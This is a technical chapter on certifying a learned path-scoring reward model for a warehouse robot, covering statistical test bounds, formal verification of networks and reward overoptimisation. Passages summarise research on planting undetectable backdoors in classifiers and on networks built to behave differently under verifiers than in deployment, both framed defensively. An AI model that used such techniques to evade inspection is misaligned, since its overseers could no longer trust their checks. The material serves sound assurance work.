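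Systems that receive few inputs but can process each one quickly are an exception. If a test takes 0.1 seconds, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.32 years for a system that gets one input a day. The warehouse scorer could also be run through its tests quickly, but having people check its answers would take far too long. Suppose the robot does 20 jobs an hour and must choose a dangerous path no more than once in a billion hours. The testers then need 60 billion jobs without a dangerous choice, which 1,000 computers could simulate and score in about ten weeks. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, and if a person needs 10 seconds per job, the labelling would take about 83,000 working years.

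Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. Someone who starts with no useful knowledge about a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another *t* hours. To be confident about the next billion hours, an assessor would therefore need either many billions of hours of testing or strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that assessors can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

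According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument is much weaker against moderate targets. The FAA accepts a major failure condition about once per 100,000 flight hours, and 100 copies could complete the necessary 300,000 failure-free hours in about four months. EASA currently allows supervised learning only up to DAL C, so learned components stay roughly within the range that tests can support.

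### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have reasons to trust a component before testing it, such as a careful development process or years of good service from a similar one. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It normally requires a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, but few assessors could defend one in that much detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor commits to only one or two statements about the failure rate and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

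Suppose the assessor has confidence θ, before the tests, that p is at most some small value ε. After n clean tests, the assessor wants to claim that p is at most a larger value b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an unacceptable scorer has the best chance of passing. Bayes' rule then gives:

confidence that p ≤ b is at least θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

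For the robot, suppose the assessor starts out 80% confident that the scorer severely overrates at most 1 in 100,000 candidates. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor can be at least 91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The tests alone would give a confidence level of only 63% for that claim. To reach 95%, the assessor needs about 17,300 clean tests, while the zero-failure bound requires 30,000.

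The improvement comes entirely from the assessor's initial 80% confidence. The same 10,000 tests would raise an initial confidence of 50% to 71%, and one of 20% to 38%. For a claim of one in a billion, they would leave the assessor's confidence almost unchanged. The method also assumes independent tests, a constant failure rate and initial knowledge that does not come from the same tests. For conventional software, traceable requirements and reviewed code can support the initial confidence. Developers of a learned scorer lack much of this evidence, so they would find 80% hard to defend.

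### The Reliability Assessment Model

Studying how a model behaves around inputs that people have already labelled can improve the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a Reliability Assessment Model (RAM) for classifiers, partly to supply this knowledge.

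The method divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, testers estimate how often real use will produce an input there and what share of the inputs there the model gets wrong. The first estimate comes from the *operational profile*, a description of how people will use the system. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

p = Σ (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the model gets wrong)

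The invented figures below use three very large cells to show the calculation.

| Type of path | Share of use | Share the scorer gets wrong | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a straight aisle | 90% | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| Around a corner | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.00010 |
| Past a glass door | 0.1% | 20% | 0.00020 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00039 |

Glass doors account for about half the failures although only 1 path in 1,000 passes one. If the testers had weighted the three types equally, they would have estimated a failure rate of 6.7%, about 170 times too high.

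Within a cell, testers can start from one labelled input, make many small changes to it and count how many of the changed inputs the model gets wrong. They choose cells small enough that the right answer should be the same throughout, so one human judgement can serve for thousands of tests. That assumption could fail for a path that only just clears a shelf, because moving the path by a centimetre might make it dangerous.

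Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of wrong answers in a cell rather than check whether any exist, since practical applications accept some risk. They tried the method on benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. To apply it to the warehouse scorer, the company would have to recast each test as a classification, such as whether the scorer ranks a given dangerous path above every good one.

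Estimating the operational profile is a major difficulty. If the scorer receives ten measurements and testers divide each into ten ranges, there are 10 billion cells, most of which will never contain a recorded path. The testers then have to estimate those cells' probabilities from a statistical model of use, and any error in that model carries over to the estimate of p.

### From a system target to a model requirement

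An assessor can use a failure rate only if someone has worked out what rate the system can tolerate. Conventional practice is little help, because aircraft engineers allocate numerical targets to hardware, but the software guidelines omit failure probabilities by design. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a tolerable failure rate for a neural network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing.

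1. The network is part of a system that warns the pilots. They are also looking for signs, so a missing warning is a minor failure, with an acceptable probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which shows how failures combine, gives missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight. After adjusting for the number of signs and the length of a flight, the budget is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.
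3. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. If the network misses each image independently with probability m, the binomial distribution gives the probability of at least 7 misses:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ(1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which would lower the component's miss rate to about 0.5 in 10,000.

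The network is therefore allowed to miss one image in ten, because the vote among 12 images corrects most single-image misses. But successive video frames look alike, so their misses are not independent. If dirt on certain signs made the network miss them in every frame, a network that missed 10% of images could also miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the budget. Pai acknowledges the dependence and argues that developers may assume independence when they set the requirement but not when they verify it, so they must also test the component on realistic sequences. By the zero-failure bound, testing the budget directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

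The warehouse scorer makes one choice per job, so no vote can correct a bad one. But a separate stopping system can lower the reliability the scorer needs. Suppose the company accepts one collision in a million jobs, and the stopping system fails once in every 1,000 times the robot needs it. The scorer may then choose a dangerous path in 1 job out of 1,000, and the company needs about 3,000 jobs without a dangerous choice to support that rate. Without the stopping system, it would need about 3 million. This assumes that no single cause can make both the scorer and the stopping system fail.

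### What generalisation bounds guarantee

Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent test images are enough to measure the network's miss rate to within 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from its true value.

This is a simple example of a generalisation bound. Such a bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's error rate on new inputs differs from its measured error rate by no more than a certain gap. It applies only if the measured data and the new inputs come from the same distribution. One basic version is:

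gap ≤ √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

Here n is the number of examples, and N is the number of models that the developers could have chosen after seeing those examples. When they test a frozen model on new data, N is 1. When they test it on the training data, N is the number of possible weight settings, because training selected one of them for its results on those data.

Suppose the scorer is a small network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each. The number of possible settings, N, is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰, so ln N is about 55,450. The scorer severely overrates 0.8% of 100,000 training jobs and 1.1% of 10,000 held-out jobs. With δ = 0.05, the three methods below give very different limits.

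| Method | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bound from the training jobs | 0.8% | 53.5% |
| The same bound from the held-out jobs | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Binomial calculation from the held-out jobs | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The first limit is valid but too loose to be useful. For a reward model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, developers would need more than 4 trillion training examples to bring the gap down to 10 percentage points. The held-out limits are much tighter because the developers froze the model before they saw those jobs. Hoeffding's inequality is still a poor choice for rare failures, because it doesn't use the fact that the measured rate is close to zero. With 10,000 tests and no failures, it gives a limit of 1.4%, about 45 times the zero-failure bound.

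Researchers have developed more refined bounds, for example ones that account for the size of the weights. EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to examine these and other methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work over two years, and their conclusions do not bind EASA. They used three aviation examples: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

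Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP Final Report* that some generalisation bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, but the bounds they computed for deep networks were inconclusive. They warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better on such a measure may do worse on new data. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, scenario simulations and error analysis. The developers of a warehouse scorer with a few named inputs might therefore meet EASA's generalisation objective partly through a bound, while the developers of a scorer built on a language model would have to rely mainly on held-out tests.

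### When the assumptions fail

If the tests are not independent, the true limit is higher than 3/n. Suppose the company had instead drawn its 10,000 candidates by taking all 64 from each of 156 jobs. If the scorer either handles every candidate in a job correctly or fails on that job, the test amounts to 156 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.9%.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector whose test set contains 3,488 real images from only 9 flights. If the detector made no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.09% with each image counted as an independent test, and about 28% with each flight counted as one. The right figure lies somewhere between, depending on how much the images within a flight resemble one another. The target is 1 failure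 in 10,000 approaches, and demonstrating it would require about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

Durand and colleagues try to avoid this problem by simulating landing approaches. Their algorithm chooses informative combinations of distance and descent angle, learns where the detector fails, and weights those regions by how often aircraft will encounter them. In a demonstration that they stopped early, the estimated failure rate was 0.0058, or 58 times the target. They suggest that a developer in this position could restrict the detector to within 2 nautical miles of the runway. The method needs far fewer tests, but its estimate depends on the simulator, which they propose to check against real flights.

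Unrepresentative sampling can make the limit wrong in either direction. Suppose 9,900 of the robot's 10,000 clean tests were on dry floors and 100 on wet ones. The overall limit is 0.03%, but the 100 wet-floor tests alone support a limit of about 3%. If floors are wet for 30% of jobs in winter, the overall failure rate that season could be as high as about 0.9%. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, criticise the use of a single failure rate for this reason. Their method estimates the rate separately for each situation, such as rain at night, and combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and each needs enough tests of its own.

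Checking whether an existing data set is representative is also hard. The MLEAP team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. They found no tool that could isolate any of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation. Galibert and colleagues explain that an objective measurement would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data are supposed to represent. They also found that including enough rare cases conflicts with keeping the data representative, as the NASA study described. The warehouse company can avoid part of the problem by recording real jobs and choosing its test jobs from them at random. That sample would represent only the recording period, which may not include winter.

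Reusing a test set makes the limit too low, because each additional version tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If the company tests k finished versions on the same paths and keeps one with a clean result, the limit becomes ln(k/0.05)/n. For 20 versions this is about 6/n, twice the usual figure. There is no such simple correction if the developers study the failures and change the model in response, because each new version then depends on the earlier results. If they train on the test paths, a clean result gives no limit for new paths. Durand and colleagues therefore propose that a separate certification team keep the test data and run the tests. The team may tell the developers what kind of conditions caused the detector to fail, but may not give them the images.

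Wrong labels can hide failures. If the labellers notice only a share *s* of the severe overratings, a test that finds none supports a limit of 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. With s = 0.8, the robot's limit rises from 0.0003 to 0.000375, which hardly matters. But *s* can differ between dangers. For a danger that no labeller recognises, such as the forklifts at the side door, *s* is zero and the tests set no limit.

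## What can be proved about a network with fixed weights

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Freezing the weights makes such a proof possible because the network is then a fixed function, made up of multiplications, additions and, usually, replacements of negative numbers with zero. Further training would change the function, and the proof would apply only to the old version.

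A *verifier* is a program that searches for such proofs. Engineers give it a question of this form:

For every input x in a set X, does the output N(x) satisfy the property P?

For the warehouse scorer, X might contain every path that runs through a detected person, and P might require each to score below standing still. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, meaning an x in X whose output violates P. If the verifier finds one, engineers can check it by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that none exists, P holds throughout X. The verifier may also run out of time without determining whether P holds. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property.

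### Two methods on a two-neuron network

The difficulty comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive, and passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the whole network is a linear formula, which standard methods handle efficiently.

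The network below is adapted from an example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017):

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x is the robot's position relative to the middle of an aisle, from −1 metre on the left to 1 metre on the right, and y is a penalty for straying. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

*Exact search* goes through the possible states of the ReLUs:

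- If only h₁ is active, x is positive and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If only h₂ is active, x is negative and y = −x, which is also at most 1.
- If neither is active, x is 0 and y is 0.
- Both cannot be active, because x and −x cannot both be positive.

No case allows y to exceed 1.5, so the property holds. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often work out the states of all the others.

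*Bound propagation* calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. The range is loose because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though they depend on the same x and cannot both be 1.

*Branching* solves this by dividing X into smaller pieces. When x is between 0 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is at most 1. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof.

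Verifiers can also keep each bound as a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the proof needs no branching. The strongest current verifiers use linear bounds like these and branch only where the bounds are too loose.

### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

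Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The warehouse scorer works similarly, except that the robot takes the highest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, seven of which appear below.

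| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
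| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved each of the other three properties for one network, taking between 5.5 and 50 hours. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, but the 41 proofs of the first property needed only about 1.5 million splits in total.

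The 35 counterexamples to the second property showed acceptable behaviour. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft was far away, and the property as written did not account for this. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network, after which they would have to repeat every proof about it.

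### What verifiers handled in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

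The ACAS Xu problems now take minutes to solve instead of hours or days. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools solved them all, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table compares these problems with some of the others.

| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Solved by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
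| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A vehicle appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to the pixels leave the label the same | 160 of 200 |

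The number of inputs that can vary appears to affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of parameters. Some of the image generators were much larger than any of the classifiers, but the best tools solved all but one of the generator problems. Part of the difference arises because the people who proposed the classifiers had removed the easiest classifier problems. The largest network in the competition was a separate image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties allowed changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values.

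The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That success rate may not carry over to a company's own network, because people proposed these problems to compare verifiers. A warehouse scorer with ten named measurements as inputs would still be a promising candidate for proof, much more so than one that received camera images.

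Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as giving at least one wrong answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result. The worst tool had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had "vibe-coded" it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

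Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore suggest that the competition eventually require tools to produce proofs. An assessor could then check the proof with a separate, simpler program instead of trusting the verifier.

### Formal properties of a reward model

Several useful requirements for the warehouse scorer fit the form that verifiers need:

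- *Score range:* every path in X scores between two stated limits. Because comparison data leave the zero point undetermined, this says little about safety, but it can show that scores stay small enough for the robot's number format to tell them apart.
- *Monotonicity in a physical quantity:* if two paths for the same job differ only in their distance from a person, the closer one never scores higher.
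- *Stable ranking:* path *a* still outscores path *b* after any small change to the measurements, so r(*a*) − r(*b*) stays positive throughout X.

Monotonicity and stable ranking both compare two scores, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network with identical weights. Finding a separate range for each score usually isn't enough. Suppose brighter light can add from 0 to 10 points to the score of every path in a scene, and *a* beats *b* by 1 point in any light. Then r(*a*) might range from 1 to 11 and r(*b*) from 0 to 10. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot use them to tell which path scores higher. If both copies receive the same light reading, the verifier can cancel its effect and find that the difference is always 1.

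A second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues used two copies to check whether a small change to any input could have a large effect on the outputs, and succeeded only on small networks. The tools have since improved. A new version of the competition's standard format lets engineers refer to several networks in one property, and the 2026 problems included 50 about monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. Collins Aerospace also contributed monotonicity problems, for networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last.

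For the warehouse, the most valuable proof would compare dangerous paths with standing still. Let X contain every combination of a scene and a path that passes through a detected person. The company would ask the verifier to prove that:

r(standing still) − r(path) > 0 throughout X

Standing still is always an option, so a path in X could then never have the highest score, even if the planner proposed a million candidates. A failure rate measured on random candidates does not guarantee this. The collision test in the section on unit tests covered 300 scenes, while this proof would cover every scene that the scorer's inputs can describe.

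The proof would apply to the numbers that reach the network, which may differ from what is in the aisle. If the scanner missed a person, the robot could still choose a path through that person. The engineers also need to define X using the inputs. "Clearance below zero" is easy to define when clearance is one of ten measurements, but not when the input is an image.

Nobody can prove that the scores match what people value, because nobody can write what people value as a property P. If the company had a formula for considerate driving, it could program the formula directly and would not need a reward model. It has only a finite set of human comparisons, and checking the scorer against all of them would prove nothing about other paths. A scorer could have every property listed above and still give higher scores to paths that startle people.

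### Learned functions whose proofs do imply safety

For some learned functions, a proof about the output does imply that a system behaves safely. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a network V that assigns a number to each state of a system, such as its position and speed. They also need a fixed policy and a model of the system, which gives the next state for any state and action. A verifier then has to prove three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

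1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
3. Whenever V is at most β and the system has not reached its goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

Suppose β is 3, α is 5 and ε is 0.1, and V is never negative. V starts at 3 or below and falls with every step, so it can never climb to 5, where the unsafe states begin. V can't fall by 0.1 more than 30 times without becoming negative, so the system must reach its goal within about 30 steps. Mandal and colleagues produced these *neural Lyapunov barrier certificates* for a policy that steers a spacecraft, showing that the spacecraft eventually reaches its destination without exceeding a velocity limit.

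V and a reward model are both learned networks that output one number, but any function that meets the three conditions can serve as V, and training is a way to find one. If training goes badly, the verifier finds a counterexample or stops without a result, and the developers have no certificate. A reward model, by contrast, is supposed to agree with human judgements, and no condition on its inputs and outputs can establish that it does.

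A certificate's guarantee depends on the model of the system and the list of unsafe states. If the warehouse model caps people's speed at 1.5 metres per second, the proof does not cover a worker who runs. Certificates are also easiest to verify for small systems. The certificates from the 2026 competition in the table above were for systems with two to six state variables.

The warehouse company could train a policy against the reward model, freeze the policy and look for a certificate. If it found one, errors in the reward model could still make the robot slow or inconsiderate, but they could not lead it into an unsafe state as long as the model of the warehouse was accurate.

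### Reward models built on language models

Many reward models are far too large for these methods. The highest-scoring one in the earlier benchmark table has 8 billion parameters, about 58 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. Language models also use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify than a simple ReLU network. The competition's benchmark for image transformers used networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because its designers wanted them small enough for verifiers to attempt.

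X is also hard to define for text, because no simple limits describe all the sentences that mean the same thing, as two limits can for a range of light levels. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, defines X indirectly. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and a small network classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generate paraphrases of a sentence, convert them the same way and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label.

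Developers could do something similar with the small scoring layer on top of a language model. But the proof would begin only after the language model had processed the text, and the model's output for a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The invariance tests described earlier would therefore remain the main evidence about the effects of rewording.

### What undetectable backdoors rule out

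Faster computers would not remove every obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's tests on held-out data look normal because inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance.

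Goldwasser and colleagues prove that suppliers can hide backdoors from two kinds of inspection:

- *The inspector can only run the model.* A supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier by building in a check for a digital signature. As long as the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.
- *The inspector can also read the weights and the training data.* The supplier follows the agreed training method but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple methods: random Fourier features, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some that cryptographers already rely on.

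Under these assumptions, no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored models from clean ones, so an assessor can't have a fast, general procedure for declaring a supplier's model free of backdoors.

The result also limits what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers whose answers stay the same when the input changes slightly, and a supplier has an undetectable backdoor for this method. A fast, sound verifier that could prove this property for the clean classifiers would fail to prove it for the backdoored ones, which lack it. That failure would make the backdoor detectable, so no such verifier can exist.

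However, a sound verifier's proofs still hold. If it proves that no change up to a given size can reverse a ranking anywhere in X, then no backdoor can reverse that ranking there with a change of that size. The result concerns how the difficulty of completing such a proof grows with the size of the problem, so it does not rule out an exhaustive search of a small network with ten inputs.

The results for inspectors who can read the weights don't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether they could be extended to such networks. The paper is also about classifiers rather than reward models. A reward model that compares two paths in effect classifies the pair, so similar attacks seem likely to work, but that would need its own proof.

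Some defences do not require finding the backdoor. The buyer could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. The buyer could average the model's answers over random variations of each input, but this works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. If the supplier provides only computing power, the buyer can supply the random numbers and require a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. A warehouse company could avoid the problem by training a small scorer itself.

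### Proofs about real numbers

A valid proof can describe a slightly different function from the one in the robot, because verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic, while the robot's computer rounds every result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a dishonest supplier can exploit the difference. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in the 64-bit format, but 0 in the 32-bit format. A supplier could hide this sum in a network and use the result to switch the network's behaviour, so that it behaves one way in the verifier's analysis and another way in the robot.

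Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks with switches that responded to the number format or the order of additions. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that rounding cannot make them exclude the exact result. Such rounding does not solve the problem, because it makes the proof valid for the real-number network but not necessarily for the rounded calculation in the product.

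In an honestly built network, the differences are usually small and matter mainly when two scores are close. For such cases, the competition organisers set a tolerance of 0.0001. If a counterexample violated the property only within that tolerance when they ran the network, the tool that produced it still received full points, but the organisers did not use it to declare another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the software running the network can affect the verdict in borderline cases.

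A company can avoid borderline cases by proving a larger margin. As with conversion, if r(*a*) − r(*b*) > 2ε throughout X, rounding errors of up to ε in each score cannot reverse the ranking. The company can't use the 0.02 measured on the test paths as ε, because it needs a calculated limit that holds for all of X. This limit is easier to calculate if the frozen bundle fixes the number format and the order of additions. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses equally spaced numbers and so has a bounded rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) attempts to certify the rounded calculation itself.

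### Credit for proofs under DO-333

In aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use proofs as certification evidence. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, emphasise two of the conditions: the method must be sound, and a proof about source code counts as evidence about the running program only if the developers have also certified the compilation.

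Urban and Miné describe how this works for conventional avionics software. Developers can prove that individual C functions meet their specifications, which replaces part of the unit testing. In one reported case, a solver completed 95% of the proof steps automatically and people helped with the rest. A compiler that has been proved correct then ensures that the results also apply to the machine code.

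For a frozen network, the trained model corresponds to the source code and the inference model to the compiled program. By the same reasoning, a proof about the trained warehouse scorer would not count toward certifying the robot until the company showed that conversion preserved the property. The company could instead run the verifier on the converted network, using the robot's own arithmetic. Either way, the proof would replace tests only for the property it covers. A proof that the scorer never gives the higher score to a path through a person would not reduce the testing needed for blocked fire exits.

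The verifier would itself need tool qualification, probably under criterion 2 if the company used its proofs to justify dropping other tests. For a DAL C component, criterion 2 means TQL-5, so the company would mainly have to test the verifier. The competition has 100 small networks suitable for this, which encode logic puzzles with known answers. Fifty of them have a counterexample, so a verifier that reported a proof for any of those would be unsound.

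## Why a tested reward model can fail when it is optimised against

The testers measured the warehouse scorer's failure rate on paths they had drawn at random. An optimiser instead looks for paths with high scores, and a path can score highly either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A harder search therefore tends to find more overrated paths as well as more good ones.

The robot's own choice among paths is a mild example. The zero-failure bound limits severe overratings to 0.0003 per candidate, but one among the 64 candidates for a job is enough to send the robot down a dangerous path. If the candidates are independent, the probability of this is at most:

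1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

At 20 jobs an hour, that would be a dangerous choice about every 2.6 hours.

Candidates for the same job share an aisle, so their errors probably aren't independent. If a glass door makes the scorer overrate several paths at once, the errors fall in fewer jobs and the limit per job is lower, possibly as low as 0.03%. The limit can't exceed 1.92%, the sum of 64 chances of 0.03%, however the errors are related.

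Testers can avoid this uncertainty by labelling only the winning paths of complete jobs. They would also need only about 3,000 labels to support a limit of one dangerous choice in 1,000 jobs, compared with about 192,000 if they tested individual candidates.

This works because the scoring model and the robot's way of choosing paths are both fixed. Training a policy against the scoring model is harder to test for, because training changes which paths the policy proposes.

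### How far selection moves the choice

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. For each output of the optimised policy, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that output has become, then average the results. The divergence is in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical.

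For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the planner's proposals that score below a given path. That path wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be that path, so selection multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the winning paths is:

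ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the formula gives about 3.17 nats. It is exact if candidates never tie, and an upper limit otherwise. If the planner could propose only two equally likely paths, the divergence could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even with a million candidates.

Since u is at most 1, selection cannot make any path more than n times as likely as before. A limit on divergence alone gives much weaker protection. Suppose a policy is 3.17 nats from the planner but is free to change the probabilities in any way. The largest share q of its choices that could be severe overratings satisfies:

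q ln(q/0.0003) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9997) = 3.17

With the same divergence, severe overratings could make up at most 1.9% of choices under best-of-64 selection but about 48% under the worst possible policy.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Measuring how true quality changes under strong optimisation would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label pairs of answers from a language model. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs, optimised answers against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

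The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n selection would do best at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. At four times that divergence, the gain would be zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

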